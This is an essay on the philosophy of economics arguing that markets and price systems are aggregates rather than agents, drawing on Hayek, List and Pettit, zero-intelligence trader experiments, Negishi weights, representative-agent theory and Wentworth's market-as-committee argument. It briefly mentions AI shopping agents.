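# Markets and Price Systems as Aggregates Without Agency

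## What markets, prices and group agents are

A market is an institution in which people and organisations exchange goods and services, usually for money, and a price is the amount of money that one unit of a good sells for there. Markets coordinate millions of people who never meet, and the results are orderly enough that journalists, traders and finance ministers often talk about "the market" as though it were a person who is nervous or wants lower interest rates. Philosophers have worked out fairly exact accounts of when a group of people is an agent in its own right, and most of them count a company or a court as an agent, but not a market. Whether they are right, and whether the answer changes once AI systems do the trading, depends on what markets, prices and agents are.

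### How a price forms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) uses "market" to cover both exchanges and the large-scale effects of many exchanges together, such as a rise in the general level of prices. Two friends who swap coats have made an exchange, but that alone is not a market. In a market, buyers compete with other buyers for the best deal, and sellers compete with other sellers. Economists call a market competitive when it has many buyers and sellers, comparable goods and nobody with an advantage in information. People in such a market are mostly price takers, meaning that they treat the price as given and decide only how much to buy or sell.

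Ten people are enough to show where a price comes from, though too few for real competition. Suppose five of them each want a second-hand bicycle and would pay at most $100, $80, $65, $50 and $30 respectively. The other five each own one, all in the same condition, and would accept at least $20, $35, $55, $70 and $90. Nobody knows anyone else's figure.

| Price | People willing to buy | People willing to sell |
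|---|---|---|
| $40 | 4 | 2 |
| $60 | 3 | 3 |
| $75 | 2 | 4 |

At $40, two would-be buyers can't get a bicycle. One of them, who would pay up to $100, offers $45, somebody else offers $50, and the price climbs. At $75, two would-be sellers can't find a buyer, and one of them, who would take as little as $20, cuts her price to attract one. At $60, the price stops moving. The two people left without a bicycle would pay at most $50, and the two who keep theirs want at least $70, so none of the four can make an offer that anyone would accept. Any price between $55 and $65 would work equally well. Economists call this a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices and trades at which every trader does the best they can and supply equals demand.

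The three bicycles that change hands are worth $245 to the people who get them and $110 to the people who give them up, a total gain of $135. No other set of trades among the ten produces a larger gain. A fourth trade, between the $50 buyer and the $70 seller, would reduce the total gain by $20. Economists have proved a general version of this result, called the first theorem of welfare economics. It states that under ideal conditions a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The conditions include stable preferences, equal access to information, no one-sided bargaining power and no side effects on third parties, and in practice they never hold strictly. The theorem also does not address fairness, since a very unequal outcome can meet its standard.

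None of the ten was trying to reach a price of $60 or create $135 of gains. If a courier firm willing to pay up to $95 joins the market, there are four buyers for three bicycles at $60. The price rises to somewhere between $65 and $70, and the $65 buyer drops out. She makes way for the courier without needing to know that it exists.

### Prices as carriers of knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek treated that last feature as the real achievement of the price system, the set of prices through which buyers and sellers adjust to one another without central direction. He was writing against central planning. A planner who knew every resource, every technique and everyone's wants would face only a problem of logic, he argued, but no planner ever knows these things, because the knowledge exists only in scattered and partly contradictory pieces. Much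 of it is mundane. One person knows of a machine that stands idle half the week, and a shipper makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central office, because statisticians must lump together items that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a new use for it appears or a source of supply disappears. Hayek thought it very significant that the cause does not matter. A few people know of the change directly and redirect tin to the more urgent use. Others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from other sources. As the price of tin rises, its users economise or switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer too. The effects spread to substitutes for those substitutes and to everything made from tin. Tens of thousands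 of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful could say why. This happens without anyone surveying the whole field, because each person's small field of vision overlaps with somebody else's.

Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network, and the producer to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials, though he conceded that producers' adjustments are probably never perfect. He also compared the price system to a single mind. Someone in sole charge of a small economy would have to attach a number to each scarce resource and use those numbers to make decisions, and prices do much the same job for many people. He added that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached the same outcome. Readers can use this comparison to argue that a market is rather like a thinker, or to explain how people can get a thinker's results without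 one.

But a price is only one number, and most of what people know about a good does not fit into it. The philosopher Lisa Herzog begins *The epistemic division of labour in markets* (2019) with customers of the clothing chain Primark who in 2014 found messages stitched into their purchases. One message read "Forced to work exhausting hours". A year earlier, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh had collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. The price of a shirt responds to supply and demand all along the chain from factory to shop, but a shopper cannot infer factory conditions from the price, because a more expensive shirt may come from a safer building or from a firm with a bigger advertising budget.

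Herzog adds that real traders rarely rely on prices alone. They gossip, read reviews and pay for market research. When a competitor starts to build a factory nearby, local suppliers hear of it long before any price moves. Herzog cites the political scientist Koray Çalışkan, who traced the world cotton trade through Egyptian and Turkish villages and local exchanges and found that a Liverpool company with a global network of informants plays a crucial part in producing the "market price" of cotton. Markets also depend on regulators, courts and a free press, which Herzog calls an epistemic infrastructure. A shopper can choose yoghurt by price and flavour because somebody else has inspected the dairy, but in global trade this infrastructure is patchy.

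A defender of Hayek can accept most of this, since Hayek wrote that a price passes on only the most essential information, but would disagree about which information is essential. Herzog also remarks that the trader in Hayek's model, who adjusts quantities to prices and considers nothing else, is more like a robot than a person and would be easy to automate, as financial firms have often found.

### Spontaneous orders and organisations

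In later work, Hayek considered what kind of thing a market is. In *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek (1964) argued that order can arise without anyone arranging it, although people who see order tend to infer that somebody did. Nobody can build a crystal by placing its molecules one at a time, but a chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal forms. Language, money and the division of labour grew in a similar way, out of the actions of people who did not intend them.

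Hayek (1968), in *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*, gave the two kinds of order Greek names. A *taxis* is an organisation, such as a household or a firm, that somebody sets up for a purpose its members must serve. A *cosmos* is a spontaneous order that has no purpose of its own, though people can use it for many purposes, including conflicting ones. An organiser can shape a taxis in detail, but only as far as the organiser's own knowledge allows. A cosmos draws on what every member knows but allows less control, because nobody can decide whom it will favour. Hayek thought it a serious mistake to use the word "economy" for both, and proposed "catallaxy" for the order of the market. He allowed that the rules of a catallaxy may be made deliberately, for example by a legislature, and that the order that forms under them is still spontaneous.

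Hayek blamed much bad political thinking on language that describes institutions as if they were people. Such language is hard to avoid. A page after coining "catallaxy", he himself wrote that competition "aims at" production at the lowest possible cost.

Hayek's distinction does not by itself show that a market is not an agent. He argued that spontaneous orders have no purpose because nobody made them, and in the 1964 essay he counted biological organisms as spontaneous orders. But a cat has goals even though nobody made it for a purpose. To decide whether a market has goals, we need a definition of agency that does not depend on where a thing came from.

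### Agents, group agents and aggregates

The philosopher Christian List defines an intentional agent in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Such an agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue what it wants, based on what it believes. For example, List goes to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there.

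Philip Pettit, List's co-author on group agency, illustrates the idea with a robot that puts objects in a bin. The robot registers where the objects are, has the goal of getting them into the bin, and moves accordingly. If someone shifts an object, the robot reaches for the new place. A sloping chute might fill the bin just as fast, but it has no representations or goals, so useful results are weak evidence of agency. The conditions do not require consciousness or biology, so animals, machines and groups can all meet them.

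An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model with tools and memory, that takes actions over many steps toward a goal. Such agents now trade for people, who are called their principals. In *Project Deal*, a week-long trial in December 2025, agents running on Anthropic's model Claude haggled over the belongings of Anthropic employees and made 186 deals. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for agents to pay for purchases with the user's approval. But some retailers, including Amazon, block AI shoppers, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

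A group agent is a group that meets the conditions as a whole and has attitudes that an observer cannot simply infer from those of its members. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. The first judge thinks there were both. The second accepts the contract but sees no breach, and the third sees a breach but no valid contract. A majority accepts the contract and a majority accepts the breach, but a majority also rejects liability. If the court votes on the two issues separately and draws the conclusion that follows, it holds the defendant liable, although two of its three members disagree. The court therefore needs a procedure for forming a view of its own.

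List's case for taking group agents literally rests on their role in explanation. Economists model a firm as a single profit-maximiser, and scholars of international relations model states as players in a game, because doing so better explains how firms and states behave. List argues that if an explanation cannot do without a property, we have provisional reason to think the property is real. A group whose members disagree can still count as an agent, as long as explaining its overall behaviour calls for treating it as one.

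The pedestrians on a street at a given moment fail this test. They sidestep one another and may even fall into lanes, but an observer who knows what each walker is doing gains nothing by also attributing a goal to the crowd. The crowd is an aggregate, a collection whose members interact and may produce orderly results without forming an agent. Cooperation does not automatically turn an aggregate into an agent. List also counts workers on strike and villagers who provide a public good together as aggregates, since the agency remains with the individuals.

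Pettit classes markets with pedestrians on a pavement. A market is far more orderly, but it has no board of directors or bench of judges. He describes the bond market, where investors trade government and company debt, as just a network of traders, each with their own goals, although politicians often talk about it as if it had a will.

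## The argument that a market is not an agent

Pettit's description of the bond market as just a network of traders is a conclusion, and it needs an argument. Put together from the usual reasons for denying that markets are agents, the argument runs like this:

1. A market has no unified goal.
2. A market has no beliefs of its own.
3. A market has no means of correcting its own inconsistencies.
4. A market has no representation of itself.
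5. An agent needs all of these.
6. So a market is not an agent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 5 is false as stated. Pettit's bin-filling robot is an agent, and although it registers some objects and a bin, nothing in its memory represents the robot itself.

### What different agents need

The argument does not need such a strong premise. Under List's definition, an agent must have both beliefs and goals, so a market that lacks either is not an agent. Showing that a market is an agent would require showing that it has both and can act on them.

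The ability to correct inconsistencies matters more for some agents than for others. A robot that registered one cube in two places at once would reach for the wrong spot half the time, but a competent designer can prevent that. Groups are more prone to inconsistency, since majority votes can conflict even when every member is consistent, as in the contract case. A market has far more members than that court, and whether it has anything like the court's procedure for settling such conflicts is open to dispute, because some traders practice arbitrage. They buy and sell related goods or contracts at inconsistent prices for a sure profit, which tends to bring the prices back into line.

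Self-representation is part of a more demanding kind of agency, which Pettit calls personal. A personal agent can recognise its beliefs and goals as its own, tell others what they are, make promises and take the blame for breaking them. Human adults are personal agents, while dogs and simple robots are not. If a market has no representation of itself, it is not a personal agent, but it could still be an agent in the way a simple robot is.

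### Speaking for a group

Pettit thinks we recognise group agents mainly by being able to engage with them. A customer asks a company for a refund, the company agrees through one of its staff, and the customer holds the company to its word. She doesn't have to infer from a pattern in the staff's behaviour that there is a company.

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) argues that group agency requires, among other things, that members organise themselves so that the group can act flexibly as its goals require. They must also go along, willingly or not, with the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a "constructed voice", such as a court ruling reached by vote. A group with such a voice can make commitments and honour them.

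Nobody can speak or make commitments for a market as a whole. A finance minister who needs a loan can call the International Monetary Fund, negotiate terms and complain if the Fund breaks them, but nobody can negotiate with her on behalf of the bond market. If she asks traders why interest rates rose after her budget, they will probably give different reasons, and none of them can promise that rates will fall if she cuts spending. Stock exchanges do have spokespeople, but they speak for the company that runs the exchange, which has little or no say over share prices.

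This is good evidence that markets are not personal agents, but weaker evidence that they are not simpler agents, since nobody can negotiate with Pettit's robot either. A group that can't talk might still pursue a goal and adjust its behaviour when something gets in the way. To rule that out for markets, we need a test that also works on agents that can't talk.

### Whether explaining a market requires an agent

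List argues that we should believe in group agents because our best explanations of firms and states need them. This argument provides such a test. Physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields for the same reason. The justification is provisional, because a better theory may not need these entities.

If we can explain a market without treating it as an agent, List's argument gives us no reason to think that it is one, but doesn't prove that it isn't. A test proposed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which List also discusses, can also show that something is not an agent. Dennett counts a thing as an agent if and only if its behaviour is "usefully and voluminously predictable" on the assumption that it has beliefs and goals. A volcano fails the test because physics predicts its behaviour better.

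Assuming a goal helps more in predicting a market than in predicting a volcano, but that does not make the market an agent. In the bicycle market of ten people, an observer could ignore the haggling, assume that the market wants the largest possible total gain, and correctly predict which three buyers end up with a bicycle. An observer could also predict how a ray of light bends in water by assuming that the light wants to take the quickest route, though nobody thinks that light has goals.

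The supposition about the bicycles also fails if the market changes. Suppose one dealer owns all five bicycles, would accept the same minimum prices as the five owners, and has to charge everyone the same amount. She earns most by selling two bicycles at $80 each, which reduces the total gain from $135 to $125. An observer who considers what each trader wants can predict both outcomes, but one who assumes the market wants the largest total gain gets the second one wrong.

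Some sceptics doubt that even courts pass List's test, because members can vote strategically. The judge who accepts the contract but sees no breach can also vote against the contract, so that the court rejects the claim, as she wanted. An observer has to know her incentives to predict the ruling, and once he knows them, attributing beliefs to the court may add little. If the sceptics are right, there are fewer group agents than List thinks, but markets still don't qualify as agents.

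### Zero-intelligence traders

In economic theory, the auctioneer in the idealised model known as the Walrasian auction could serve as the mind of a market. The auctioneer calls out prices and adjusts them until supply equals demand. But Sunder (2023) points out that most real institutions hardly resemble this model, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that traders would have an incentive to mislead the auctioneer about what they want.

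Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested that guess by replacing human traders with programs that named prices at random. Ladley (2012) describes the design in a review, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers. Every buyer had a private value for each unit of an unnamed commodity, and every seller had a private cost. They traded in a continuous double auction, where anyone can call out a bid or an offer at any time. Each new bid must beat the last, and a sale happens as soon as a bid meets an offer.

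In some of the markets, the traders were business students, who had four minutes to trade. In others, they were programs that picked whole-number prices between 1 and 200 and did not learn from experience. Some programs were "constrained", meaning they could not name a price at which they would lose money. The rest could name any price in the range.

The students and the constrained programs both obtained close to 99% of the possible gains from trade, while the unconstrained programs obtained about 90%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

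The bicycle example shows part of the reason. Suppose that each buyer sends a program that bids at random between zero and that buyer's limit. The $100 buyer's program will outbid the $50 buyer's program about three times out of four because it draws from a wider range, so the bicycles mostly go to the people who value them most. But if the $50 buyer happens to buy from the $20 seller, the $65 buyer may not get a bicycle, and the total gain is then $120.

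Later researchers found limits to the result. Ladley reports that Cliff and Bruten reran the simulations in 1997 and found that random programs match human traders well only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* dropped the assumption that traders can keep drawing new prices, and in its simulations avoiding losses was no longer enough to make the auction efficient.

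Gjerstad and Shachat make the most direct attack in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. They first dispute Gode and Sunder's further claim that prices in the constrained markets converge to equilibrium. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the constrained programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs with a simple form of learning. Convergence therefore seems to need some learning, though not much.

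Their other objection bears more closely on agency. Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a discipline that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that no exchange could impose it, because the organisers don't know what the goods are worth to each buyer. To enforce it, the organisers would have to question buyers and confiscate any spare cash. The ban is instead an assumption that traders turn down bad deals.

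If that is right, the experiment does not quite show that order can arise without purpose. The constrained programs have no aims themselves, but they behave like people who want to avoid a loss, which is a modest purpose. The unconstrained programs seem to produce order without even that, since they achieved 90% of the possible gain, but this figure depends heavily on the values and costs. If all five bicycles changed hands regardless of price, the total gain would be only $55, or 41% of what is possible. Still, the purpose that Gjerstad and Shachat found belongs to the individual traders, not to the market.

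Models of random trading also explain a good deal about real exchanges. Ladley describes a model by Farmer and colleagues in which orders arrive at random. Tested on data from the London Stock Exchange, it accounted for 96% of the variation in the gap between the best bid and the best offer. Duffy and Ünver reproduced bubbles and crashes, which journalists often describe as the market's moods, with programs that traded almost at random but tended somewhat to stay close to earlier prices.

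### Price caps and trade bans

Markets can look as though they resist interference. When a government caps the price of bread, queues form, the loaves get worse and some customers pay the baker extra. When it bans a trade, the goods arrive through intermediaries. When a currency collapses, people carry on trading in foreign money, goods or favours. If an animal found one path blocked and tried another, we would say that it wanted to get somewhere, without requiring it to state its goals.

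One could therefore judge markets by their behaviour too. The tests would be whether they persist and adapt, whether their past affects what happens next in ways that no single trader controls, whether different interventions produce different responses, and whether the old pattern returns after a disruption. Markets do well on all of these tests. For example, existing inventories, contracts and debts affect later trade, and trade usually recovers from disruptions.

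The criteria for agency that a market meets are too loose to pick out agents, because a river meets them too. A river lasts for thousands of years in a bed that its own water cut, responds differently to a dam and to a dredger, and finds another way down to the sea after a landslide.

We should also expect rerouting from many people who each adjust separately. Suppose the town caps the price of a bicycle at $40. Four people now want one, and only two owners will sell. The $100 buyer is willing to queue all morning. The owner who wants at least $55 refuses to sell for $40, but agrees when the $80 buyer offers her another $25 for a rusty lock. Both gain, and neither cares whether supply equals demand.

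A rule can change market prices even when no trader responds to it. In laboratory markets with human traders, a price ceiling slightly above the equilibrium price pushes prices down at first, although in theory it should have no effect. Economists had suggested that this happens because the ceiling changes how people bargain. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, ran the same kind of market with random programs that avoided losses and ignored the ceiling. The equilibrium price was 46.5. With a ceiling of 47, the average price fell to 45.01, because the auction rejected bids and offers above the ceiling and so removed high prices but not low ones.

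The programs reproduced five of the seven effects that earlier experiments had found with people. The other two depend on memory and differences in bargaining ability, which the programs lacked. Because these price ceilings were above the equilibrium price, the simulations don't provide direct evidence about queues or bribes, but they do undercut the inference that a patterned response comes from an agent.

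Each step in a market requires somebody to expect a benefit from it. A defender of market agency might answer that a cat is also a mass of separate adjustments, made by its neurons, but a cat can wait in the cold for an hour to catch a mouse without each paw needing a share. When fishing crews compete for a shrinking stock of cod in open waters, they may all be better off if everyone holds back, but a crew that holds back alone leaves more fish for the others. As cod becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives the crews a further reason to fish the stock that the market depends on. This suggests that the cod market does not have the goal of keeping itself going.

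### Markets as social groups

A market might still be more than a collection of individuals. In *Why are markets social groups?*, the philosopher Balcerowski starts from Margaret Gilbert's account of social groups, which emphasises people's readiness to act together. Traders seem to fit this account badly, because they often don't know whom they will trade with and never announce that they are ready to act together. Balcerowski therefore revises the account so that people can be ready to act with partners they haven't yet identified, and can express this readiness implicitly.

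Buying and selling can be something traders do together, even though a buyer and a seller don't seem to share a goal, since one wants a low price and the other a high one. Balcerowski compares several rival theories of joint action and argues that they all require a shared standard for success. A sale can meet that requirement because the two parties can agree on what counts as completing it even while they disagree about the price. A market is then a group of people who are jointly ready to trade with somebody or other.

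Balcerowski does not claim that such a group is an agent, and the account gives no reason to think so. List's striking workers act together much more fully, with a common aim and often a plan, but List still attributes the agency to the individual workers.

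## The goals of a market

The argument's first premise is that a market has no unified goal, which seems obvious when ten people are haggling over bicycles. But economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, a competitive equilibrium is the best outcome by a certain measure, and a system that reliably reaches such an outcome looks as though it has a goal. Whether this undermines the premise depends largely on what the measure is and where it comes from.

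### The first welfare theorem

By the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. To prove this, suppose that reallocating the same goods could make one trader better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, that trader could not have afforded her new bundle, or she would have bought it already. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than what they spent, or they could have bought it and used the change to get something better. So the new bundles together cost more than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain the same goods at the same prices.

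Nobody in this proof wants the outcome to be efficient. Efficiency would also be a strange goal, because it puts almost no limits on who gets what. For example, an outcome in which one trader owns all the goods and wants to keep them is efficient.

### Negishi's weights

The economist Takashi Negishi found a measure that does single out an outcome. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), he proved that an equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. A trader's utility is a number that is higher for bundles she likes more. Her weight is the inverse of her marginal utility of income, the extra utility she would get from one more unit of income. A trader who would gain little utility from an extra dollar therefore gets a large weight.

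Take two traders and two goods, x and y, with 10 units of each. Their utilities are:

- Trader A: 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln y
- Trader B: 0.2 ln x + 0.8 ln y

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each further unit worth less than the last. With these utilities, A always spends 80% of her income on x and 20% on y, and B does the reverse. Let p be the price of x in units of y.

Suppose first that A owns all the x and B owns all the y. A keeps 8 units of x whatever the price. B has an income of 10 units of y and spends 2 of them to buy 2/p units of x. Demand for x equals supply when 8 + 2/p = 10, so p is 1.

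Now suppose A owns only 5 units of x and B owns everything else. A keeps 4 units of x. B's income is 5p + 10, and B spends a fifth of it on x, which buys 1 + 2/p units. Demand equals supply when 4 + 1 + 2/p = 10, so p is 0.4.

| | A owns 10 x, B owns 10 y | A owns 5 x, B owns the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Price of x | 1 | 0.4 |
| A ends with | 8 x, 2 y | 4 x, 0.4 y |
| B ends with | 2 x, 8 y | 6 x, 9.6 y |
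| Incomes of A and B, in units of y | 10 and 10 | 2 and 12 |
| Weights of A and B | 1 to 1 | 1 to 6 |

With logarithmic utilities, a trader's marginal utility of income is one divided by her income, so her weight is her income. If the two traders count equally, the first outcome scores 3.60 and the second 3.09. If B counts six times as much as A, the first scores 12.6 and the second 13.9. The ranking reverses because ownership differs between the two cases, while tastes and the quantities of goods stay the same.

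Negishi's proof shows where the weights come from. If the second case starts with equal weights, the best division gives A 8 units of x and 2 of y. The matching price is 1, so her bundle costs 10 units of y. But the goods she owns are worth only 5, so her weight has to fall. Negishi proved that some set of weights makes every trader's bundle cost exactly what that trader can afford. The weights therefore depend on the budgets, and in general nobody can know what the market "maximises" without first working out the equilibrium.

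An important exception is a market where traders arrive with fixed sums of money instead of goods. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) cites classical results by Eisenberg and Gale, which cover the utilities of A and B. In this case, the equilibrium maximises the sum of the logarithms of the traders' utilities, each weighted by the trader's budget. An observer can therefore know the weights in advance. They stay the same if half the x rots, but they change if A gives B some money.

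Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, describe the weights as "one dollar one vote". They add that the initial distribution of property, rather than free trade, creates the inequality in the weights. To illustrate, they imagine a world with only one good, say money, where nobody has anything to trade and everybody keeps what they have. This equilibrium maximises some weighted sum of utilities. I think this is a serious problem for anyone who treats the weighted sum as a goal, since a world in which nobody does anything also maximises one.

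An equilibrium also minimises a quantity. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) describes it as the point where the highest weighted sum of utilities meets the lowest value of a related sum. For each price, the related sum adds up the utility that each trader could reach if her budget were her only limit. In the second case above, with weights of 1 to 6, that sum is lowest at a price of exactly 0.4. If the maximum were evidence that the market wants the traders to do well, the minimum would be equal evidence that it wants to limit their opportunities.

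Some climate economists use Negishi's weighted sum as an objective. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, explains that RICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, resets the weights in every period so that no transfer from rich to poor countries would raise the total. When Lang gave everyone's welfare equal weight instead, the best uniform carbon price for 2025 rose by about 15%. When he also let the price differ between countries, total emissions were 21% lower than with Negishi weights. Much of the difference in the uniform price comes from Africa, which has the highest marginal damages from climate change but gets little weight because it is poor. Resetting the weights makes sense for simulating a market, but an objective that modellers must change every period to make the current distribution of wealth ideal is a poor candidate for a goal.

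### Representative agents

If the traders' total purchases always matched those of one imaginary consumer, we could predict the market by working out what that consumer wants. Economists call such a consumer a representative agent.

In the 1950s, the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when a representative agent exists for every possible distribution of income. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, state his condition in terms of Engel curves, which show how a person's purchases of a good change with income. The curves must be straight lines with the same slope for everyone, so that an extra dollar leads to the same extra purchases whoever receives it.

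A and B fail this condition, because A would spend 80 cents of an extra dollar on x and B only 20. If both goods cost 1 and each shopper has an income of 10, they buy 10 x and 10 y in total. If A's income is 5 and B's is 15, they buy 7 x and 13 y. Total income and prices are the same in both cases, so an observer who saw only the totals and took them for one shopper's purchases would think she had changed her mind.

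The bicycle market meets Gorman's condition because a bicycle is worth a fixed number of dollars to each person, however rich they are. The five people who value the bicycles most, at $100, $90, $80, $70 and $65, end up with them no matter who owned them at first. That is why supposing that the market wants the largest total gain predicts the outcome. The assumption that a person's valuation doesn't depend on their wealth is reasonable for a second-hand bicycle but much less so for a house, because wealth heavily affects what people will pay for one.

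Jackson and Yariv instead require the representative to have the same kind of utility function as the people represented, but for only one set of weights. They find that when people consume goods privately, such a representative exists only if utility is linear in consumption. This excludes most of the utility functions economists use, in which each additional unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before.

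Without such restrictions, total demand can behave strangely. A trader's excess demand is the amount she wants to buy minus the amount she already owns. For an ordinary consumer, it changes smoothly with prices, depends only on relative prices, and has a total value of zero, because she can spend no more than her goods are worth. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s that these are the only properties that must carry over from a single consumer to a population. Any excess demand function with these three properties can be produced by some population of ordinary consumers, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero.

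*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) describes the consequences. A population may choose one bundle when it could have had another, and later choose the second when it could have had the first. The market may have several equilibria, and prices may not return to any of them after a disturbance. Kirman and Koch showed that the result holds even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

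The theorem shows only what can happen. Kirman also reports work by Jean-Michel Grandmont, who found that total demand becomes orderly if people's preferences differ widely enough. People in Grandmont's model don't have to maximise anything as long as they stay within their budgets, like the random programs in Gode and Sunder's auctions. In the extreme case, total demand is exactly that of a single consumer who spends a fixed share of income on each good. The population then behaves like one consumer with one goal, which is a by-product of averaging.

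### A representative whom nobody agrees with

Even when a representative agent exists, it may not share the preferences of the people it represents. Kirman gives an example that he credits to Michael Jerison. Two people each receive a fixed share of total income, and their total purchases always match those of one consumer with ordinary preferences. Both people prefer what they buy in situation T to what they buy in situation S, but the representative consumer prefers S.

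An economist works out the representative consumer's preferences by following total purchases through many small changes in prices and income. A change counts as an improvement if one person gains $3 and the other loses $2. On the way from T to S, each person may gain $3 when an extra dollar matters little to them and lose $2 when it matters a lot. Every step is then an improvement for the representative consumer, but both real people end up worse off.

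It is unclear how often this happens. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* points out that small changes in people's preferences remove the conflict in the early examples. But *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) proves more generally that a representative consumer can exist even when no measure of social welfare would make the actual distribution of income the best one.

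Kirman's example doesn't show that a market is an agent, because nobody acts on the representative's preference for S. Both people would refuse a move from T to S. Someone who believes in market agency might still cite the example, since no member shares the representative's preference, and a group agent is supposed to have attitudes that an observer can't simply infer from those of its members. But people do act on the attitudes of a group agent such as a court. When a court holds a defendant liable although most of its judges disagree, bailiffs collect the money.

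Models with a representative agent also predict poorly. Kirman describes a model in which the authorities require investors to put down more of their own money when they buy shares on credit. The rule constrains only some investors, so the representative who matched the market before the change no longer matches it afterwards. Economists were also puzzled that total consumption in the United States responded so little to changes in income, because a single forward-looking consumer should have responded more. Richard Clarida reproduced the pattern with a model population whose members save for retirement and differ only in age. Here the better explanation mentions the individuals, which is the opposite of what List's argument for group agents requires.

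### Markets as committees

In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, explained that a market would be much simpler to reason about if he could treat it as the maximiser of a single utility function. There seemed to be a good reason to do so. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with her original drink and three pennies fewer, which theorists call a money pump. It is very hard to extract money from an efficient market in this way, so its preferences seem to be consistent.

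Wentworth (2019) argued in *Why Subagents?* that a system can be safe from money pumps without having a utility function. For example, a committee might need a unanimous vote to change its pizza order. If one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever of the two pizzas it already has. Nobody can exploit the committee, because no member ever agrees to a loss. But the committee isn't indifferent between the pizzas, because an indifferent person would switch for a free olive, and here one member would still veto the change. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it ranks some pairs of options and not others.

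Wentworth thinks a market works like this committee. A would veto a move from 8 x and 2 y to 4 x and 0.4 y, and B would veto a move back. The distribution of wealth is a hidden variable that depends on which trades happened earlier.

In Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), Alice cares more about peppers, Bob cares more about mushrooms, and one mushroom costs three peppers. An outsider offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he refuses. The market price is the same in both cases, so the outsider can't predict the answer from the price. The total number of peppers also differs, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, but the economy of A and B shows that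 ownership matters even when the totals are fixed.

The first of Soares's two replies in the dialogue is that the market may have preferences about who gets what, as well as about totals, in which case "Alice gains" and "Bob gains" are different outcomes. Wentworth answers that the market's preferences would still have gaps. Suppose one offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice would veto the first and Bob the second, though accepting both would leave Alice two peppers richer and Bob no worse off.

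Soares's second reply is that sensible traders would not let this happen. Alice and Bob would accept both offers, Alice would give Bob a pepper, and each would gain one pepper overall. They might not need side payments. Suppose both know that they will get one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other, the reverse happens. They can agree in advance to accept whichever arrives, because that makes each of them much richer on average.

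Wentworth came to agree. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell describe two friends, John and David, who both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. Anchovy is David's favourite and John's least favourite. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. These vetoes sometimes stop them from trading mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, which would leave both better off. Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract under which a lottery decides whether each gives up his veto. With the right odds, they eat anchovy just as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a group with such gaps in its preferences has a reason to keep signing these contracts until it maximises a single utility function.

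They challenge economists by asking, "If there's no representative agent, then why ain't you rich yet?" Someone could charge for arranging the missing contracts.

One answer is that the contracts are hard to arrange. Wentworth and Lorell note that the argument assumes the friends have the same beliefs about which offers will come, and that it is a little odd for people to consider the future when they make contracts but not when they trade. Traders also hide what things are worth to them. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both buyer and seller do this, no voluntary scheme can generally guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Besides, friends who expect a pepperoni offer could accept anchovy as a step toward it without settling how they rank anchovy against mushroom in general.

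If the traders insured one another against everything and agreed on the odds, Negishi's weights would stay constant. The contract would fix each trader's share of later gains and losses, no matter whose warehouse burned down. The initial weights would still depend on what each trader owned at the start. Real insurance markets cover some fires and illnesses, but not most changes in people's fortunes.

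### Whether a shifting or incomplete goal is enough

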